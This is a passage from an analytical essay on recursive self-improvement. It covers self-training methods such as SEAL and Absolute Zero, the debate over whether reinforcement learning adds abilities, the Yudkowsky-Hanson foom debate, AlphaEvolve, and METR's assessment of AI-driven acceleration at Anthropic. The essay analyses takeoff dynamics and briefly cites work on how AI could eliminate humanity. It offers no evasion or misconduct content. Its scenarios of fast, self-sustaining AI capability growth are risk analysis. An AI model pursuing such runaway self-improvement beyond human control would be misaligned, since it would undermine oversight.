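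Forgetting is a more serious problem for long-run improvement. When the researchers applied a series of self-edits to the same model, one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. Gains can accumulate only if the model keeps them, and SEAL has no mechanism for protecting what the model learned earlier.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. But in both studies, the model supplied only data and settings, and a fixed procedure updated the model.

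### Setting its own problems

SEAL needed questions from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own exercises, each involving a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Ordinary Python runs the program to produce the answer key and checks the model's answers.

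The same model proposes exercises and solves them, and RL trains it in both roles. As a solver, it earns a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. As a proposer of valid exercises, its reward depends on s, the share of solving attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1; reward = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

An exercise that the model solves in one of eight attempts scores 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight scores 0.125. Exercises that it always or never solves score zero. This scoring favours hard but solvable problems, so the exercises should get harder as the model improves.

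The only example that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers to exercises, though, since every starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The scores below average the results on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, with equal weight for the two subjects:

| Starting model | Before | After | Points gained | Odds of success multiplied by |
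|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 46.8% | 7.0 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.7 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2% | 50.4% | 10.2 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1% | 53.3% | 13.2 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 3.2 | 1.25 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though its exercises were all about code, so the training helped with more than coding. But when Absolute Zero started from the base Qwen2.5-7B, self-training only matched conventional training. Its average was almost exactly the same as the 46.7% of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

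Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to solve exercises but not to propose them. It scored 45.4%, so about 80% of the gain came without rewarding the model for proposing better exercises. Adding that training, the part of the loop that most resembles recursive self-improvement, raised the score by only 1.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because both roles use the same weights, so training one may improve the other.

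### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, pretraining limits how far self-training can go, much as a frozen model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. If RL adds new abilities, each round of training can raise the limit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RL mostly draws out existing abilities. Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

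pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 80% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and 50% for the RL-trained model.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

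A model given many attempts at a problem may guess the right answer. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in one grade-school mathematics set. Of the 25 such problems it solved, it used valid reasoning at least once on 24, so guessing doesn't explain the result there.

Absolute Zero's benchmark scores come from one attempt per problem, so they can't show whether its models gained new abilities or became more reliable at using old ones.

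Other research provides opposing evidence. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which long RL runs, or training on tasks that combine skills, produced behaviour that researchers could not get from the base model even with extensive sampling. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL, and three larger models also improved. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the base models could occasionally solve the chains.

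*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. RL failed when it rewarded only complete success, but rewarding each correct step raised the rate to nearly 50%. This is a large practical gain, though by Yue and colleagues' measure the base model could already do it, since a 0.5% success rate gives about a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Rewarding each step also requires a person or program that can identify the correct steps.

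RL seems better at recombining skills than at inventing them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with and build expressions with new structures, although some structures remained hard. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL produced strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but in most settings accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

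Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reconciliation in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained tiny language models on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock has probably changed and the player should try a hammer. They wrote all the pretraining data, so they could control how often a model would switch tools before RL began.

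The RL method compares attempts in groups. The model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. Across 400 runs, the expected number of such groups predicted whether a run would learn to switch. The chance was 10% with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. When the training data showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made the model even less likely to switch. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

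If the same threshold held elsewhere, a skill that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 35,000 attempts for an even chance of being learned, and one that succeeds once in a million would need about 35 million. Whether RL can teach a skill would then depend partly on how many attempts the training run includes. These numbers are only illustrative, because the threshold varies with the training recipe and these models were thousands of times smaller than ordinary language models.

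The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that RL sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Self-training could therefore plausibly compound. Once a model has learned one rare skill, it may sometimes succeed at tasks it always failed before, and RL can work on those next. The loss of range that Yue and colleagues observed would limit this, because RL can't reward a rare approach that the model has stopped trying.

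### Different models, different gains

The same training method can help some models much more than others. Absolute Zero improved Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by 13.2 points but Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2. Llama also gained only 4.5 points from RL on human-made problems, so the self-made exercises weren't the main cause of its small gain. Comparing points also exaggerates the difference between models somewhat. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, Llama's gain was close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

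The most likely explanation is that RL needs useful behaviour to reward, and some base models produce more of it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started 3.6 points behind the general Qwen model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, which suggests that its coding ability helped it learn from exercises about code. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) reports that Dream, a model adapted from Qwen, improved sharply after only about 100 training steps. The paper suggests that RL reactivated abilities inherited from Qwen, but doesn't test this.

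Results also depend on chance. In the key-and-hammer experiments, the same base model could learn the switch in one run and fail to in another, so a single failed run on a Llama model would be weak evidence about the whole family.

Larger models gained more from self-training, which Zhao and colleagues take as an encouraging sign. The 7B and 14B coding models started with almost the same average score, but the 14B model gained 3 points more. This suggests that size helped in a way the starting score didn't capture. That matters for recursive self-improvement because self-training doesn't make a model larger.

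### Plateaus and collapse

In Absolute Zero, the 3B model appeared to plateau on tasks similar to its training exercises, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps. Other self-training loops have stopped improving sooner. R-Zero also uses a proposer and a solver, but no outside program checks the answers. The proposer's reward depends on how consistently the solver gives the same answer. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer soon stopped producing usefully different problems, at about the stage where the solver had leveled off in earlier work. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this change.

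*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play training often becomes unsustainable after early gains and may collapse. The paper gives two reasons this can happen. A system may require variety within each batch of problems but return to the same kinds of problem in later batches. It may also produce problems that look different but exercise the same skill.

Models that train on their own prose can also lose variety. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation of a model continued 4,200 prompts, and a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those to make the next generation. Vocabulary narrowed even though only the text passed from one generation to the next. Two StableLM models were among those that lost variety fastest, Qwen models lost it more slowly, and SmolLM2-1.7B lost it slowest. The filter judged quality, but nothing in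 the loop checked whether the output was correct, as Python does in Absolute Zero.

An outside check doesn't guarantee continued progress, but without one a model can reinforce its own mistakes or repeat itself. None of these experiments shows later rounds adding more than earlier ones. But most used short training runs and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about what a leading company could achieve with far more computing power.

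### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go

The most impressive case of a system training on its own output is an older one, AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to learn the board game Go without any human games. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead to find better ones. Training then made the network more likely to suggest those better moves, which made the next search stronger. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human.

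Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, presented this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. Yudkowsky read Hanson as expecting accumulated knowledge of that kind to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind had also pulled ahead with a simple design and without buying specialised components from a network of other firms. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human, even though no program was redesigning itself.

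Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could progress quickly in narrow areas. The dispute was over whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to need the same complexity. He accepted that small, secretive teams sometimes make big advances, but thought this was rare.

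In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was still overestimating the size of the jump. Christiano asked whether neural networks had noticeably changed the long-run graph of chess-program strength.

Yudkowsky is right that AlphaGo Zero shows human content is unnecessary in at least one difficult field, though, as Hanson points out, that field was narrow. Hanson proposed judging the question by the complexity of the broadest capable systems. By that test, today's language models don't fit either man's position well, because their training method is fairly simple but they learn from a large amount of human-written text.

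Go's rules also let a computer work out exactly what position follows any move and who won at the end of the game. The program can play millions of games for the cost of the electricity and hardware. It plays against itself, so its opponent is always at the right level, and winning these games is the actual goal.

Open-ended work has none of these advantages. No program can calculate exactly how customers will react to a new product or whether a drug will be safe. Finding out takes time and money, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Absolute Zero can use Python to check what a program outputs, but not whether the program is worth writing. Its exercises are also only a stand-in for the mathematics and programming that people want from it. An exercise could earn a high reward because it is tedious, yet teach the model very little.

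Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn it under the same rules. He predicted that critics would then argue that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. His reply is somewhat persuasive in areas where computers can check results easily, such as much of programming and formal mathematics. Progress there could be fast, but it would be little evidence of how fast progress would be in areas where each check requires a slow experiment.

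### Sharing a change to the weights

A self-trained model is harder to share in parts than a scaffold. SEAL, for example, stores each update as an addition to the existing weights:

W′ = W + B × A

Here W is a large table of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product is the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an update with 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A needs about 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The update is small enough to send to someone else, but it only works when added to the original W. Another model may have tables of different sizes. Even if the sizes match, a weight in the same position will generally have a different function, because each model's training arranged its weights differently.

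If a model's original weights are private, outsiders can't use the update that self-training produces. This is close to the language barrier that Yudkowsky expected between AIs, so on this point self-training fits the local picture of foom better than scaffold code does.

Anyone with the same base model can still use the change, and many developers build on the same open models. Zhao and colleagues released their trained models, code and logs, so other teams can use the models or repeat the training. Their training method also raised the average score of every model in the table above, though by very different amounts.

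Training data generated by one model can also improve another. In SEAL's single-passage test, data from GPT-4.1 improved Qwen 95% as much as SEAL's own data did, measured against training on the passage alone. With 200 passages, it improved Qwen 62% as much. A rival without the data or the weights may still be able to train on a model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training could take a small model beyond its original range.

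Gains from self-training are tied to one model, which can also be inconvenient for the company that owns it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes weight updates as a slower but more stable way to keep improvements, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. But weight updates are stable only as long as the company keeps building on the same weights. If it switches to a newly pretrained model, it can often keep its scaffold but has to repeat the self-training. The parts of the self-training worth keeping are then the data and the recipe, which a competitor could also use.

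## What happens when a developer uses its models to build their successors?

The loops described so far either left the base model unchanged or retrained a small one that someone else had built. A company that trains leading models from scratch can use its current model to help design, program and test the next one, which can then help with the one after that. In this case, the system that improves is the company, made up of its staff, models and computers.

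### A small saving in a large training run

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early example with measured results, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. Gemini proposes programs, automatic tests score them, and the agent builds on the best ones, much as the DGM searches for better scaffolds. But Google applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing systems, including the software that trains Gemini.

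Training a language model involves multiplying large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide one of these multiplications into smaller ones, which made that piece of code (a "kernel") 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up another common piece of AI code, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. By May 2026, it had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

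A model helped train its successor, but only slightly. Making the kernel 23% faster saved only 1% of the training time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time originally. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Doubling the speed of training would take about 69 savings of 1% each. A shorter training run also makes a model cheaper without making it more capable, unless the developer spends the savings on something else.

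The effect on labour may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers can spend the saved time on other research, but a list of faster kernels doesn't measure how much of that research they get done.

### Counting the work that AI does

Companies have tried to measure their progress in automating research more broadly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few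 days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Claude may lead a quarter of the work partly because cheap AI labour lets staff start many projects they would otherwise have skipped.

Estimates of how much more productive AI makes technical staff vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's technical document for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Anthropic also reported that its average engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research output.

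### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of progress itself. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes them at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its training methods, and figures for headcount, computing power and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR then wrote a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public.

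The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

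Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for the index measuring capability poorly.

The result depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's estimates were lower than METR's. It put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its September technical document for Claude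 Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in a later one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Whether the figure has reached 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, defines a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic meets it if progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The index alone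 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because its confidence interval extends well below 2.

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" how much acceleration there was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the policy.

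### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but considers that estimate very uncertain. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, METR claims only that AI is probably responsible for "a majority" of it, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI raised the rate of progress from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes raised it to 1.9.

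METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start to grow faster, so this can't explain the acceleration, but other things could, such as a good new training method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration, in April 2024, when the best ECI score across all developers began to rise 90% faster. That was about as large as Anthropic's recent acceleration, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't doing much research at the time, so the rate of progress can nearly double without recursive self-improvement. Evidence for AI's role therefore has to come from somewhere other than the ECI.

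METR had such evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. According to Cotra, the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the current acceleration. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

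The attribution to AI therefore rests largely on METR's word. METR regards this as far from ideal, and there was some disagreement within its team. Still, there are reasons to take its judgement seriously. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although it does accept free use of their models. Mowshowitz also observes that the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the hidden evidence seems to have changed some minds.

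The public evidence for AI's role is much weaker. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because one person's gain isn't the same as an acceleration of the whole company. In May, METR had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other problems, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

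Human researchers still run the process. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On this account, people are still essential to Anthropic's feedback loop. This fits Yudkowsky's description of the period before takeoff and Hanson's view equally well.

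### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps.

Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on its "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI research speeds up only the efficiency of the algorithms. If each factor normally supplies half of the growth, or one unit a year, doubling the growth means going from two units a year to four. Computing power still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration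 is and how much of it comes from AI.

The second step concerns what researchers need besides their own time. They have to test their ideas, which takes computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important:

rate of discovery = constant × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery requires 3², or 9, times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to 4 to 9 times as much labour.

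The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When research goes faster, researchers also use up the easy discoveries faster, so they need more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it used to, so the extra labour has to come from AI. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster research, the necessary speedup would be perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. She compares it to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

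The answer is very sensitive to the first number. The table applies the first two steps to different rates of progress, on the assumption that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally:

| Speed of capabilities progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 allows for productivity gains from modest to 25-fold, even before the third step. The figure of 1.7, for the part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, gives a gain of about sixfold.

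The formula in the second step matters just as much. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, tripling the rate of discovery would require only about 5 times the labour. With an exponent of one-third, it would require 27 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive study of how well labour can replace experiments in AI research. AI might also make experiments more efficient, such as by choosing better ones or by speeding up the code as AlphaEvolve did. Each hour of computing power would then produce more discoveries, so a smaller labour speedup would be enough.

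Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the assumptions are so flexible that the agreement is weak evidence. Her more general point still holds. Unless experiments and training compute also speed up, a given acceleration in capabilities requires a much larger acceleration in labour. This explains how staff could honestly report enormous personal gains while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

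Cotra's extrapolation that superintelligence could arrive within a year also assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up research enough to raise the rate of improvement further. A doubled rate doesn't establish that better models will keep raising it.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. Fully automating research isn't enough, because a laboratory with no people would still slow down if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find.

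Their basic model follows two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Capability, C, is what the trained model can do. The model also uses elasticities. If a 1% rise in one thing causes a 0.5% rise in another, the elasticity is 0.5. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if:

(effect of A on the pace of discovery) + (effect of C on the pace of discovery) × (effect of A on C) > 1

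Each effect is an elasticity. The first measures how past discoveries directly affect new ones, and it is below 1 in most industries because good ideas run out. The product of the other two describes the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better models and better models find better algorithms. The left-hand side plays the same role as r in the growth equation.

To estimate the strength of the loop, they rearrange the condition into three factors:

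(return to research) × (effect of C on research effort) × (effect of A on C) > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, because multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has historically added 6.5 points to the ECI. The remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, must then exceed 1 / 6.5, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

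Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has actually added around 9% since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, short of the 1 needed. They call this calculation rough, and they think the 9% has been rising recently, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

The threshold moves a lot with the first factor. Their survey of the evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress quite different from the one they chose. If research effort still triples each year and the 6.5 stays fixed, these estimates imply:

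| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold each year and training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5, the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI measured about 15 points a year after April 2024. If efficiency only tripled each year, the expected rise would be about 17 points.

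### Does the November evidence change the estimate?

METR's report appeared seven weeks after the paper. In this model, a doubled rate of progress doesn't prove that the loop has passed the threshold, because a weaker loop can also double the rate.

Suppose that people and growing computing power would produce one unit of progress a year without AI's help, and that each unit of progress leads to s further units through the loop. The total is:

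1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.5, progress settles at twice its old rate. Yudkowsky's reactor works the same way when k is below 1 and an outside source supplies neutrons at a steady rate. The reactor multiplies that supply by a fixed factor, and the reaction doesn't run away.

METR's central figure of 1.9 corresponds to an s of 0.47, and its range of 1.3 to 3 to values from 0.23 to 0.67. All of these values are below 1, and the range includes the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. So their model, with the inputs they chose before METR reported, can account for a doubling without self-sustaining acceleration.

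This calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new rate, which it may not have. If s were 1 or more, progress would never settle, and it would pass through twice the old rate on its way up. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the rate is changing, and the evidence leans slightly towards further acceleration. In the part of its report translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased again. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

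Updating the three factors one at a time is harder. Nothing in the public report helps update the 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort may have increased, but the public evidence is mostly the Slack polls. The method for estimating the return to research works only when algorithmic progress is steady, and Anthropic's no longer is if METR is right. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort rose faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

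Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". AlphaEvolve's kernel is a small example. Once a part that takes 5% of the training time is very fast, the other 95% limits any further speedup. If AI helps mainly with things that are easy to check, such as the speed of code, the spurt would end when the harder parts become the bottleneck.

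They also separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and METR warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Hanson raised this objection of narrowness to AlphaGo Zero. It has less force here because programming and AI research are much broader than Go, though they are still a small part of what an economy does.

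### Is a company the "local" unit of 2008?

At Anthropic, staff and agents make many separate decisions about what to try next, and each new model comes from a new training run, whereas Yudkowsky pictured an AI that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still counts such a system of people, agents, automatic tests and computers as recursive improvement if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for the next. The paper reserves "autonomous" recursive self-improvement for cases where AI does most of the work with limited human direction. According to METR, Anthropic hasn't reached that stage.

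A company is still a single project, so it is a good candidate for the local unit. In some ways it resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm, more than it resembles Yudkowsky's AI. Anthropic's staff work with models that nobody outside the company can use, and the company won't reveal what is driving the acceleration. Yudkowsky dismissed Engelbart's tools because they left their users' brains unchanged. The engineers' brains haven't changed either, but a growing share of the thinking now happens in the models.

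A company of agents also differs from an ordinary economy in how improvements spread. Training one worker doesn't train the others, whereas a developer that finishes a better model can put it into all its agents at once. Yudkowsky expected improvements to spread through an AI's hardware in this way. But the human staff and the chips don't improve along with the model, and if Cotra is right about experiments, they are the company's bottleneck.

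The evidence on outside help is mixed. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, growth in computing power supplied a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute before the acceleration, and better algorithms supplied the rest. If total growth then doubled while computing power kept growing at its old rate, computing power's share would have fallen to just under 30%. Yudkowsky's view predicts such a fall in the outside share. But this calculation overstates the fall, because researchers also need bought computing power to discover better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

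Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop that passes through the market. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. They note that this works for a single company as well as for a whole economy, and that it is obviously happening already. Hanson treated trade as a way of spreading gains, and it does benefit Anthropic's customers and suppliers, but it also gives Anthropic the means to improve faster. A company can therefore depend on the wider economy for nearly everything it uses and still get further ahead of its rivals, if it gains more from trade than they do.

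METR's assessment can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers, because it compares the company only with its own past. If every leading developer has doubled its pace for the same reason, they are all progressing faster but the gaps between them are much the same.

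## How quickly do improvements reach competitors?

Whether the gaps between developers stay the same depends on how long a company can keep an improvement to itself. Scaffolds have turned out to be fairly portable, so a leader that wants to keep its improvements from competitors has to rely more on secrecy than on the incompatibility Yudkowsky expected. Secrets leak in several ways, and the leader can do very little about some of them.

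### How improvements get out

Improvements reach competitors fastest when the developer publishes them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It published the weights and a paper describing the training method. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, using about $30 of computing. The result confirmed that the method worked and that outsiders could use it, though the group's model was nowhere near as capable as R1.

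Staff also take what they know to their next employer. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, the best models had passed that level only two months earlier. Meta also spent heavily on computers, so it's impossible to say how much of the recovery came from what the new staff knew.

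Competitors can learn about a product's design by using it. Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming agent that works in a terminal, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google released one in June. Anyone using such an agent can see which tools it calls and how it breaks up a task, which are a large part of its scaffold. OpenAI and Google may not have needed to learn this from Claude Code, since open-source agents of this kind already existed.

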